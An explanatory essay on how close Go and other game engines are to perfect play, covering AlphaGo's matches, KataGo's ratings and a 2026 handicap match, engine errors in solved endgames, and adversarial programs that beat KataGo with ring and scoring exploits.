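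### Game 4 against Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol lost his first three games against AlphaGo. In the fourth, AlphaGo played Black, and Lee won after playing a strong move at 78 that people later called "God's Touch". AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply, move 79. The value network still gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate did not drop sharply until around move 87. AlphaGo chose moves 81, 83 and 85 using estimates that still favored Black.

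Black may still have had a winning line after move 78 and lost it through AlphaGo's play over the next few moves. Or the position may already have been lost, and the 70% reflected games in which White would have made mistakes. Nobody has searched the position exhaustively, so the choice between these explanations depends on the judgement of strong players and engines. Either way, the estimate took about eight moves to reflect that Black was losing.

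The search sometimes finds unlikely moves. In game 2 AlphaGo itself played move 37, which *AlphaGo* also puts at 1 in 10,000, and the move helped it win. The search had run enough simulations of that move to identify it as strong, but in game 4 it apparently ran too few of Lee's best line.

Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reports that Lee said after the game that the program was not perfect, and that Hassabis said the loss would help the team identify weaknesses. One loss cannot prove Lee right, because if 19×19 Go at that komi is a win for White, Black loses even with perfect play. The collapse of AlphaGo's estimate is better evidence than the result, but it is evidence about AlphaGo's judgement and doesn't prove that a particular move was wrong.

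### Elo ratings and the missing ceiling

Elo ratings turn results into points on a scale. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the expected share of wins is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to about three wins in four. The rating gap implied by a match score is D = 400 × log₁₀(wins/losses). A score of 89–11 gives 400 × log₁₀(8.09), or about 360 points. Because luck can affect the result of a hundred games, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 250 to 490 points.

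For a 100–0 result, the formula gives no finite rating gap. At most, one can say that a loss rate below 3% means a gap of at least about 600 points.

Silver and colleagues also ran a tournament among the versions and some older Go programs, with five seconds a move. The Elo ratings were 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee, 4,858 for Master and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. The 327-point gap between the top two predicts that AlphaGo Zero would win 87% of their games, close to the 89% it won in the long match.

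Ratings measure differences between the players in a pool, and the starting point of the scale is arbitrary. No perfect player took part, so the rating of perfect play is unknown. A rating of 5,185 could be a few hundred points below it or several thousand.

Match results can, however, show that a program does not play perfectly. A perfect player scores at least half in any match where it takes each colour equally often, so a score clearly below half rules out perfect play.

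Assuming each program had Black in 50 games of the 89–11 match, at most 50 of Master's 89 losses came with the theoretically losing colour, so Master lost at least 39 games that perfect play would have won. AlphaGo Zero's 11 losses could all have come with the losing colour, so the score alone does not show that it played imperfectly. But a version of AlphaGo Zero later lost games to AlphaZero with both colours, so that version did not play perfectly either.

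Each earlier version of AlphaGo lost to a later one. AlphaGo Lee looked unbeatable to many people in 2016, but nineteen months later it had lost 100 games out of 100 to AlphaGo Zero. These losses show that the earlier versions did not play perfectly. The newest version had not yet met a stronger opponent, so its record left open whether it played perfectly, as AlphaGo Lee's record had in the spring of 2016.

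AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its top-ranked move without any search. Adding five seconds of search raised the rating by more than 2,100 points. Search cannot improve the results of a perfect player, so the network alone did not play perfectly.

### KataGo since 2019

KataGo has continued to improve, and its training history is public. The run that ended in June 2020 reached a rating more than 700 Elo above that of the June 2019 run. At that gap, the older version would win about one game in 57.

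Volunteers have supplied the computing power for KataGo's current training run since November 2020. By late 2026 they had contributed more than 106 million training games, and the project had produced 958 networks. According to KataGo's training site, the project added two stronger networks trained by outside contributors in March and April 2026. In August it switched to transformers, a newer type of network that the developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all their earlier models. In September they reported that training problems were probably still limiting the transformers, and they expected further gains from fixing them.

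The size of these gains is hard to state exactly. The site's ratings come only from games between KataGo networks, and according to the site, they might be mildly inflated as a result. A new network can raise its rating by exploiting a mistake that its predecessors share, without doing better against other opponents. The ratings also compare networks at an equal number of visits, which favours large networks that use more computing time for each visit.

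Picking the best of many networks also introduces a bias, since the top one is likely to have been lucky as well as strong. In the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, a user noticed that the leading network's rating fell significantly as more games came in. KataGo's developer explains that, because of this bias, the site ranks networks by their estimated rating minus two standard deviations.

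None of this casts doubt on the trend. The site also estimates that each doubling of speed may be worth 150 to 250 Elo, which means that the faster of two otherwise identical copies would win 70% to 81% of their games. By the test above, the slower copy cannot be perfect. (The figure applies to ratings based on a few hundred visits a move. Longer searches probably gain less from each doubling.)

If KataGo's ratings stopped rising, that would not prove that it played perfectly. Two perfect players would split their games evenly, with the same colour always winning, and have equal ratings, but so might two programs with the same blind spots.

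### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 KataGo played three games in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player. Humans can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms (Go Magic, *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo*, 2026), so the organisers gave Shin a handicap and extra time to make the chances roughly equal.

Shin played Black in every game and started with two stones on the board. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, estimates this advantage at about 17 points. 凤凰网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), from a Chinese news site, gives 18.5 points and a 99% chance of winning for Black at the start. A reader of Go Magic got an estimate of 19 points from an engine.

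Shin had five hours, plus 30 seconds a move after that. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds and could not calculate while Shin was thinking. In a 290-move game, KataGo therefore had at most 48 minutes. With five hours, it would have had about six times as long for each move.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
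| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The first game went badly for Shin after KataGo played an unexpected early move. *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026) described the defeat as evidence that AI was a wall even Shin could not get over, ten years after Lee Sedol's match with AlphaGo.

Shin changed approach for the second game and opened with a long, well-studied corner sequence. This filled much of the board while the handicap was still intact and left KataGo less room to catch up. KataGo fought back in the middle of the game, and Shin said afterwards that the game had seemed lost at one point. The game took about 4 hours and 50 minutes. According to 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, the win made Shin the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap.

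The third game had no large-scale fighting. Shin attacked at move 80, built a large framework from the top of the board towards the centre, and turned it into territory. Shin then played safely and kept recounting the score.

Before the match, people in the Go world thought that a single win would be a success for Shin. The Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, cited by 凤凰网, pointed out that KataGo had won overwhelmingly when it gave other professionals two stones. So Shin's two wins in a row were an achievement. But three games are a small sample, and a score of 2–1 is compatible with Shin having anything from a 9% to a 99% chance of winning each game on these terms.

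Many headlines left out the two-stone handicap. 서울신문's *신진서, 인류 최초로 AI 카타고 벽 깼다…4시간50분 접전 끝 승리* (2026) described Shin Jinseo as the first human to break through KataGo's wall, and mentioned the handicap only in the summary. Two days later, 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) mentioned it in neither the headline nor the summary. In English, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also left it out of the headline. Other headlines included it, such as 한's *신진서, AI 카타고에 2점 접바둑 승리, 기신전 승부 원점...카타고 첫 패* (2026).

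The omission matters because Lee Sedol and Ke Jie both played AlphaGo on even terms, so Shin's two wins cannot be compared directly with Lee's one. Shin told 이데일리 (*AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서*, 2026) that it would be good to try less favourable terms next time.

### Losing from a lost position

Nobody has proved that two stones are enough for Black to win with perfect play, but an 18-point head start makes it very likely. If so, KataGo's position was lost before its first move in each game. Even a perfect player could then have lost games 2 and 3, because perfect play guarantees only the value of the position, which was a loss. The two defeats therefore do not prove that KataGo made a mistake.

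On the same assumption, the first game does prove that Shin made at least one losing mistake, because Shin played Black, started from a winning position and lost.

Giving a handicap also tests a skill that perfect play does not involve. When every move loses against correct play, a player who wants to win has to choose moves that are likely to make the opponent err. As Allis noted, a solution does not help the player find such moves.

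The points allow a more exact statement. Let v₀ be the value of the starting position for Black. Each time a player makes a move that is worse than the best one available, the value shifts in the opponent's favour by some number of points. Add up Shin's losses over the whole game and call the total L_S, and call KataGo's total L_K. The final margin for Black is then exactly

margin = v₀ − L_S + L_K.

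With v₀ = 18.5, Shin lost an estimated 14 more points than KataGo in the second game (L_S − L_K = 18.5 − 4.5) and 7 more in the third.

The result does not determine L_K itself. In the second game, KataGo may have played perfectly while Shin lost 14 points, or KataGo may have lost 10 points and Shin 24, and the final score would be the same. Playing the series a thousand times would give a very precise figure for the difference between their losses but leave both totals unknown. The starting value is also uncertain, since it comes from engines like KataGo.

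The same holds for every match between a person and a program. If a future champion needed only one handicap stone, the gap between people and engines would have narrowed, but the engines could be as far from perfect play as before. Finding L_K requires comparing KataGo's moves with exact values. Husna and Müller (2024) made this comparison for a set of endgame puzzles small enough for a solver.

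## Learned engines checked against exact answers

### Go endgame puzzles

Late in a game of Go, safe stones often divide the open points into small areas that no longer affect each other. Müller's endgame solver analyses each area separately and then finds the best order of play across all of them. This lets it solve positions that take more than 60 moves to play out.

Husna and Müller, in *Analysing KataGo*, tested KataGo on 22 such puzzles from a book by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. In each puzzle White moves first and wins by half a point with perfect play, so one mistake can lose the game. They added two easier sets: 126 positions from games in which the solver played out nine of the puzzles perfectly, and 371 positions made by removing parts of another puzzle. The table gives the share of positions in which KataGo chose an optimal move, with an early, weak network and with a recent,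 strong one.

| Test set | Weak, no search | Weak, 100 visits | Strong, no search | Strong, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 puzzles | 40% | 44% | 58% | 74% |
| 126 positions from perfect games | 78% | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 371 reduced positions | 96% | 97% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Searching longer did not remove the errors. As Husna and Müller raised the search limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then fell. In one puzzle only K1 wins, but KataGo rated White's chances below 40% after every move and spent almost all its visits on a losing one. In another, it found a winning move after 1,600 visits but switched to a losing one when it searched further. KataGo had particular trouble with long corridors of similar value, where it often chose a simple capture worth slightly less.

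Husna and Müller also had KataGo play out the 126 positions against the solver, with 500 visits a move, and it kept the win in 90.8% of the games. Because the puzzles are decided by half a point, these figures probably understate how well KataGo plays endgames when it has a larger lead.

People had overestimated strong programs before. Researchers assumed that the two best programs for Awari, a board game in which players sow and capture seeds, were almost perfect. A complete solution in 2002 showed that the programs chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

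### Chess endgames

Chess has exact answers for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the two kings. Programmers compute these endgame tablebases backwards from checkmate, much as Schaeffer's group did for checkers. In *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, revoof announced the first free seven-piece set. There are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal seven-piece positions.

The eight-piece tables are incomplete. *Op1*, a February 2026 post on the blog of the chess site Lichess, presents a partial set of 63 TiB. The set covers positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file, so neither can promote unless something is captured first. These are only 1.3% of the 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings in real games.

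Restricting the set to positions with a facing pair of pawns saves a great deal of work. When a pawn promotes, the position becomes a different eight-piece ending, whose table must already exist. Computing all endings with a rook and three pawns against a rook and one pawn, for example, first requires 175 other eight-piece tables. Only a capture can break up a facing pair of pawns, so the partial set needs only its own tables and the seven-piece ones. According to Lichess, full eight-piece tables are not expected soon.

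Chess as a whole remains unsolved because the game starts with 32 pieces, and going from seven pieces to eight multiplied the number of positions by about 90. Players also don't have to capture, as they do in checkers, so a search from the opening would reach the tables much more slowly. Chess has roughly 5 × 10^44 legal positions. The searches that solved checkers, Othello and the 5×6 Go board each covered at least several thousand times the square root of the game's number of positions. At that ratio, solving chess would take a search of at least 10^26 positions, tens of millions of times as many as the Othello search covered.

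The tables make it possible to count an engine's mistakes exactly. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection*, tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Their test covered every three- and four-piece position in the main endgames where such a mistake is possible. These are the totals for the 20.6 million four-piece positions:

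| Network | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (60 updates from random play) | 2,061,880 (10%) | 171,936 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,581 (0.23%) | 714 (0.0035%) |

With three pieces, the strong network made 5 mistakes in 54,031 positions, and search removed all of them.

Most of the remaining errors come from the value network. In one position, the program chose a drawing king move over a winning one until it had run about 12,000 simulations. In another, the policy network ranked the winning move first, but a search of up to 1,600 simulations rejected it because the value network rated a drawing move slightly higher. Search helps only once it reaches positions the value network evaluates correctly. Husna and Müller add that the same line of research found five-piece endgames far too difficult for the strongest network of the time, even with deep search.

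### Whole games on small boards

Endgame tests begin near the end of a game. On a small enough board, researchers can check an engine from the first move.

Ahmad, Sturtevant and Bowling (2021), in *Measuring the Solution Strength of Learning Agents in Adversarial Perfect Information Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Chinese checkers, in which players race to move their pieces into the opposite corner. They used a 4×4 board with three pieces a side. A solver had already established the value of each of its 309,452 legal positions, and the first player wins with perfect play. They designed one measure for each of Allis's three degrees:

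- For an ultra-weak solution, they asked whether games between two copies of the program end with the correct result. After 12 rounds of training, the first player won every game.
- For a weak solution, they let the program play first and followed every possible reply by the opponent. The program won 98.0% of these lines after 20 rounds of training and 97.6% after 40.
- For a strong solution, they compared its choices with the solver's in every legal position. It chose almost perfectly in positions that can arise when it plays first, and less well elsewhere.

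The program therefore does not weakly solve even this tiny game, because an opponent who knows a line in the remaining 2% can win. The percentage should be compared with the 88.6% of lines that an untrained program won with the same amount of search.

Counting only lines in which the opponent plays optimally would not help the program, though Ahmad and colleagues wonder whether it would be fairer. As long as the first player is winning, every reply loses, so all replies are equally optimal and none can be left out.

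They also noticed that training games became very short, about five turns, once the first player had learned to win. They suspect that the second player, facing a loss whatever it did, no longer preferred one move to another. If so, self-play stopped providing the stubborn defence the first player needed to practise against.

In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested an AlphaZero-style program on standard Connect Four, where players drop discs into a 7×6 grid and try to line up four. The program played 60 games against itself and departed from the exact solver's choices in every one. It matched the solver on 78.5% of moves, and the first mismatch usually came within the first two moves. In 56 positions reached by random play, it matched the solver on 33.

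These figures overstate the number of losing mistakes, because the solver ranks faster wins higher and a slower win can count as a mismatch. But in the game that Kong and colleagues trace move by move, the position changes between won, drawn and lost, so some of the errors did change the result.

The second game was Chomp. Players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. On a square board, the first player wins by taking the square diagonally next to that corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. The program played every winning turn correctly on the 9×9 and 10×10 boards. No such simple rule is known for non-square boards, and the program matched the solver on only 61% of moves on the 9×10 board and 47% on the 10×11 board.

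Kong and colleagues then added the solver's answers to the training. On the 10×11 board, the new program made no mistakes in 60 games against itself, but it still chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 random positions.

Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, studied networks that were never trained. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote every weight from the rules of each game, and the networks choose their moves without search. Six of the games were small enough to check every reachable position. The largest, Connect Four on a 4×5 board with three in a row to win, has 104,399 positions where the game is not yet over. The networks play all six games perfectly.

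The networks reach this standard partly by storing answers. While building a network, the language model could solve the game exhaustively and record the correct move wherever the network's general rules failed. The small Connect Four network has 751 such entries, and the 4×4 Othello network has 2,537.

On the standard boards, Garrido Merchán had no such list and could report only win rates. The Connect Four network won more than 99% of its games against random moves but lost every game against a program that searches four moves ahead. The Othello network won about 87% against random moves and lost every game against a program that searches three moves ahead. Allis solved Connect Four in 1988 and Takizawa has solved Othello, so when Garrido Merchán describes these two games as solved in none of Allis's senses, that can apply only to the study's networks.

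The study's chess tests show why it is not enough to count only moves that change the result. A player with a king and rook against a bare king can keep a won position for a long time without getting any closer to checkmate. Garrido Merchán therefore also counted how often each move brought mate closer. The rook network did so in 7% of positions and won 0.57% of 3,000 complete games against the best defence. It often gave the rook away. Go under superko does not have this problem because every game ends, so a player who never gives up a win eventually wins.

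### From solved positions to the full board

None of these error rates carries over to 19×19 Go. The solved positions are small, nearly finished or divisible into separate parts, and a full-board opening is none of these. Müller's group at the University of Alberta said in a 2024 talk that we can estimate how close engines are to perfect play in specific endgames, but not in general.

These tests could understate or overstate how often engines err on a full board. Errors grew quickly with size in the chess tests, which suggests that they would be more common there. But KataGo has played about ten times as many training games on 19×19 as on any other board size, and composed endgame puzzles are unlike most of its training positions. Engines' own estimates are the main remaining evidence about unsolved boards.

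### The fair komi

In *AI opinions on "fairest" komi by board size*, KataGo's developer, lightvector (2020), measured Black's win rate from the empty board at different values of komi. The results here are for area scoring and count a draw as 50%.

| Board | Half a point below the fair komi | At the fair komi | Half a point above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 (fair komi 9) | 99% | 50% | 2% |
| 9×9 (fair komi 7) | 70% | 41% | 13% |
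| 19×19 (fair komi 7) | 56% | 49% | 41% |

With perfect play, every row would be 100%, 50% and 0%. The 7×7 row comes close, which is why lightvector thinks 9 is probably the true value there. On 19×19 the win rate barely changes from one komi to the next. The estimate of 7 is the komi at which KataGo's games against itself come out about even, and it could differ from the game-theoretic value by several points.

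On 11×11, KataGo's fairest komi is about 6, which differs from the exact value of the game. Under area scoring on a board with an odd number of points, the margin must be odd when every point belongs to one side or the other. The estimate falls at 6 because lightvector could not tell whether the value is 5 or 7. On 19×19 under Japanese rules, the uncertainty is between 6 and 7, which gives a fair komi of 6.5.

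### KataGo's opening books

An opening book stores analysed positions from the start of a game. To build its books, KataGo repeatedly picks a promising position, searches it with the moves already in the book excluded, and adds the best move it finds. It then searches again with that move also excluded, to evaluate the remaining moves. As a result, KataGo spends thousands of visits on moves it would otherwise barely examine, including low-probability refutations that an ordinary search can miss.

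On 7×7, the book's evaluations of the main lines hardly changed as it grew to 50 times its earlier size. The developers think a program that followed the book and then searched deeply might be close to unbeatable. Its moves could amount to a weak solution without anyone being able to prove it.

Results on larger boards are less settled. On 8×8, a line that looked drawn after millions of search visits was in fact lost. According to *KataGo 9x9 opening book is up now!*, the first 9×9 book rejected the 3-4 point, an opening move that KataGo had earlier rated as probably optimal. The 2026 edition is about 70% larger than its predecessor. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the major openings kept their evaluations, but some positions deeper in the book changed from winning to losing.

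The 5×6 book uses a komi of 4, which is the proved value. This agreement is a weak test because van der Werf and Winands had published that value years before. The books for larger unsolved boards predict 4 points on 6×6, 9 on 5×7 and 6 on 5×8, which a future proof could check.

On 7×7, KataGo's analysis and earlier human analysis give the same result, a Black win by 9 under area scoring. This is some evidence that the result is correct, because people and neural networks tend to make different mistakes, and two separate errors would be unlikely to produce the same number. But the two analyses are not fully independent, since KataGo's developers had the program search more deeply in lines that people had called optimal when building its book. Both analyses also examine only some of the possible moves, so they could miss a good move that looks bad to both people and the network.

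Under Japanese rules, KataGo's figure is a point lower than Li's because of a cut by White at move 12, which earlier human analysts had missed. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) notes that another program's published games already contained the key moves in 2011, but nobody had concluded from them that the figure should be lower.

### Mistakes per game

In the 2017 mailing-list thread begun by Cai, Brian Sheppard guessed that top human players make about 12 errors per game. Sheppard assumed that Black wins at a komi of 6.5 with perfect play, and noted that Black wins only 51% or 52% of championship games. On that assumption, players must make enough errors to offset almost all of Black's advantage. Sheppard added that other models would give other numbers.

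A simple model gives a much smaller one. Each mistake that changes the result hands the win to the other side, so Black wins whenever the number of such mistakes is even. If they occur independently, with an average of m per game for both players together, Black's share of wins is

(1 + e^(−2m)) / 2.

A share of 52% gives m ≈ 1.6, and 51% gives m ≈ 2. Twelve such mistakes would make the split almost exactly even. Sheppard's errors must therefore either include some that cost points without changing the winner or come from a different model.

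The same formula applied to KataGo's 56% on the full board gives about one result-changing mistake per game. This estimate assumes that Black wins at 6.5 komi with perfect play, which nobody has proved. It also doesn't account for the possibility that one side's position is easier to play, as lightvector found on many board sizes.

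## Opponents trained to find a losing line

A weak solution must hold against every opponent, so a program does not have one if even a single opponent can reliably beat it from positions the program should win. The matches described so far were between players trying to play good Go. Since 2022, researchers have also trained programs solely to beat KataGo, whether or not their moves work against other opponents.

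Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, point out that such an opponent gives a lower bound on exploitability. A perfect player wins at least half its games if it takes each colour equally often. Measured in win rate, exploitability therefore runs from 0 for a perfect player to 50 percentage points for a program that some opponent always beats. If an opponent wins a share w of its games, then

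exploitability ≥ w − ½.

If an opponent wins 60% of its games, exploitability is at least 10 percentage points. A 40% win rate doesn't establish any exploitability by this measure, because all of those wins could have come with the colour that wins under perfect play.

### Training against a fixed copy

In ordinary self-play, both players use the same network and both improve. Wang and colleagues instead trained a program, the adversary, against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and the adversary learned only from its own turns. They call this victim-play.

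The adversary's search also differs from the usual kind because, on KataGo's turns in the tree, it picks moves according to the move probabilities from KataGo's own network. On the adversary's turns, it follows the normal selection rule. A move that loses to the correct reply can therefore score well if KataGo is unlikely to find that reply. In the small tree from the first part, a player who knew that White always missed the one refutation of A could safely play A.

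The adversary started from random weights and would have lost every game to a strong program, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against an early, weak KataGo network. They moved on to a stronger network whenever the adversary won more than half its games. After reaching the strongest network they could confidently rate in 2022, they gradually increased KataGo's search, up to 131,072 visits a move.

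The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, and in the games it could only place stones or pass. Training the adversary took about a million games and 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

### An attack on the scoring

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by exploiting how the rules count dead stones, which are stones that their owner can no longer save.

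When people finish a game, they usually agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. These games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count nearly every stone still on the board as alive. The adversary surrounded one corner and scattered stones through the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo could have captured the scattered stones but passed instead, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. KataGo then got no points for the empty areas that bordered the adversary's stones as well as its own.

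In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one move away from losing by about 86.

KataGo lost these games under the rules they were played by, though a human referee would have given it most of them. Some people suggested that it had learned to pass when a person would. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its optional settings for human-style play, and that it had trained on these scoring rules more than on any others. The losses show little about KataGo's ability to fight, however, and the attack stopped working once KataGo searched 32 positions a move.

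Wang and colleagues then changed KataGo's code so that it could not pass while it had a legal move outside its own safe territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. But the patch created a new weakness in seki, a position where the first player to move loses stones, so the right choice is often to pass. Another adversary learned to set up sekis in which the patched KataGo had to give up its own stones.

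### The ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched program and got a different attack, which also works on KataGo without the patch. It goes roughly like this:

1. The adversary builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain that closes into a ring.
2. The adversary surrounds the ring from the outside, often loosely.
3. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The adversary captures the ring and wins the game.

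For most of the game KataGo usually gives itself a winning chance above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

The table shows how often the adversary won against KataGo without the patch. The last column applies the bound above, assuming that each side played each colour equally often.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Exploitability at least |
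|---|---|---|---|
| no search | 1,000 | 100% | 50 points |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 47 points |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 32 points |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 22 points |

The last two rows come from small samples. With 50 games, a 72% score is compatible with a true win rate of about 58% to 84%, all above half. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. A search of ten million visits takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

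They also measured how much search KataGo needs to avoid the trap. A Go expert on the team picked ten positions from games KataGo had lost, each the last point at which it could still have won. With the 1,600 visits it had used in the games, KataGo's first choice was wrong or inconclusive in all ten. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. The team then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits a move. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five.

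Nobody fully understands why neural networks misjudge rings. In a March 2026 Go Magic interview, *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, David Wu suggests an explanation. Players often judge an eye by the four points diagonally next to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is usually false, meaning that its owner may eventually have to fill it. This rule of thumb can fail for a group that loops back on itself, which may live with two eyes that both look false. Such groups are rare in self-play, and Wu thinks the network misjudges them by applying patterns it learned from ordinary groups.

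The adversary only makes rings and wins on boards of 12×12 and larger. Every board with a proved value is far smaller, so tests against those values would not have exposed this weakness.

### A beginner that beats KataGo

The adversary is a very weak player in ordinary games. A novice on Wang and colleagues' team beat it by 36.5 points with one colour and 65.5 with the other. The team also let the public play it on the KGS server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's grade.

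KataGo beats professionals, beginners beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings cannot represent this circle because they give each player a single number. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this pattern, because anyone could beat KataGo by training a stronger program for longer, but a weak player can beat it only by exploiting a specific flaw.

Other engines have the same flaw. The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, with no further training and while still using KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves. Both are open-source programs modelled on DeepMind's, and people almost never beat them at the settings used. Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a private copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the copy had 800 visits a move, though at that setting it may have been only as strong as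 a good professional.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on KGS at the time, which ran a version of KataGo that the team had not worked on. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move. Others have since used the attack to beat several more engines.

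Pelrine even won after giving the KGS bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would beat any opponent almost every time, so this loss, unlike one from the empty board, leaves no practical doubt that the bot made a mistake.

### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings. This worked against the original adversary, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against the newest network at 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. The retrained adversary won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 games at 100,000.

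Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence over a longer period and tried two more. For each defence they trained new adversaries against the improved program, since a program that has learned to beat one attack may still lose to a slightly different one. Each adversary used 600 visits a move. The last column gives the computing power used to train the adversary as a share of that used to train the defender.

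| Defender | At 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits | Attacker's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer network | – | 78% | 467% |

Tseng and colleagues trained a different adversary for each version of KataGo, so the higher figures for May 2024 may reflect a better adversary rather than a KataGo that was easier to beat. FAR.AI, the research institute where several of the team worked, summarised the December result in *Beyond the Board* (2024) as showing that attacks had become harder but the defences were still incomplete.

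By 2024, KataGo's developers had added ring positions that online players found to its training, and a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games started from such positions. The new adversaries won with rings of a different shape. The one that beat the May 2024 network builds a larger, oblong ring.

Another adversary found an attack that doesn't use a ring. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to recapture one stone, but superko forbids the move because it would recreate an earlier board position. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. KataGo had trained with superko rules, and one of its inputs marks the moves they forbid. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, though it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

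**Repeated attack and defence.** Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary against KataGo, then KataGo against that adversary, for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries at moderate search but lost to the last one, which still won 42% of games when KataGo used 65,536 visits. A separate adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train that KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

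The nine rounds also made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The 2022 network, which lost easily to ring attacks, won 66% of its games against the defended version when both had 4,096 visits. The attacks used 18 times as much computing power as the defences.

The engines known to have the flaw use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network might have trouble recognising a large ring. A transformer can combine information from the whole board in a single layer, so Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with one. They estimate that it plays at the level of top human players when it uses 32,768 visits a move. An adversary adapted to it still won 78% of games using rings.

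This is weaker evidence than the results for KataGo, because the transformer had about a sixtieth as much training as KataGo's December 2023 network. The attacker had more than four times as much training as the defender, although most of it was earlier training against KataGo. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause, but don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the flaw.

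*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games published by Wang and colleagues, this network had what the paper calls an attack probability of 24%, compared with 70% for a purely convolutional network of similar size. But the adversary in those games was trained against KataGo rather than the new network. The defences above also did well against existing adversaries and then lost to new ones.

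### KataGo in 2026

In the March 2026 interview, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but Wu still calls the underlying problem unsolved. The developers have made progress mostly by adding examples, and the number of possible cases is enormous. The groups can differ in their liberties, the size of their eyes and the kos between them, and three or four groups may be fighting at once. There can always be a combination that the network has not learned. People, by contrast, usually understand rings after seeing a few examples.

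The KataGo project switched to transformers in August 2026, five months after the interview. AI Sensei, a service that analyses people's games, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights since it adopted them. But users' games contain few rings, so this is little evidence of how the new networks would do against an adversary trained to beat them. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues attacked was far weaker than KataGo's, so their result does not settle the question either.

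### How much the attacks count

The adversary needed long access to KataGo. It required about a million games, and its search consulted KataGo's own network. Such access would matter a great deal to someone hoping to beat a private engine in a tournament, but Pelrine learned the method from game records and used it against a bot whose network the team had never examined. The need for access also does not affect whether the program has solved Go, because a solution must hold even against an opponent who knows every move the program will make.

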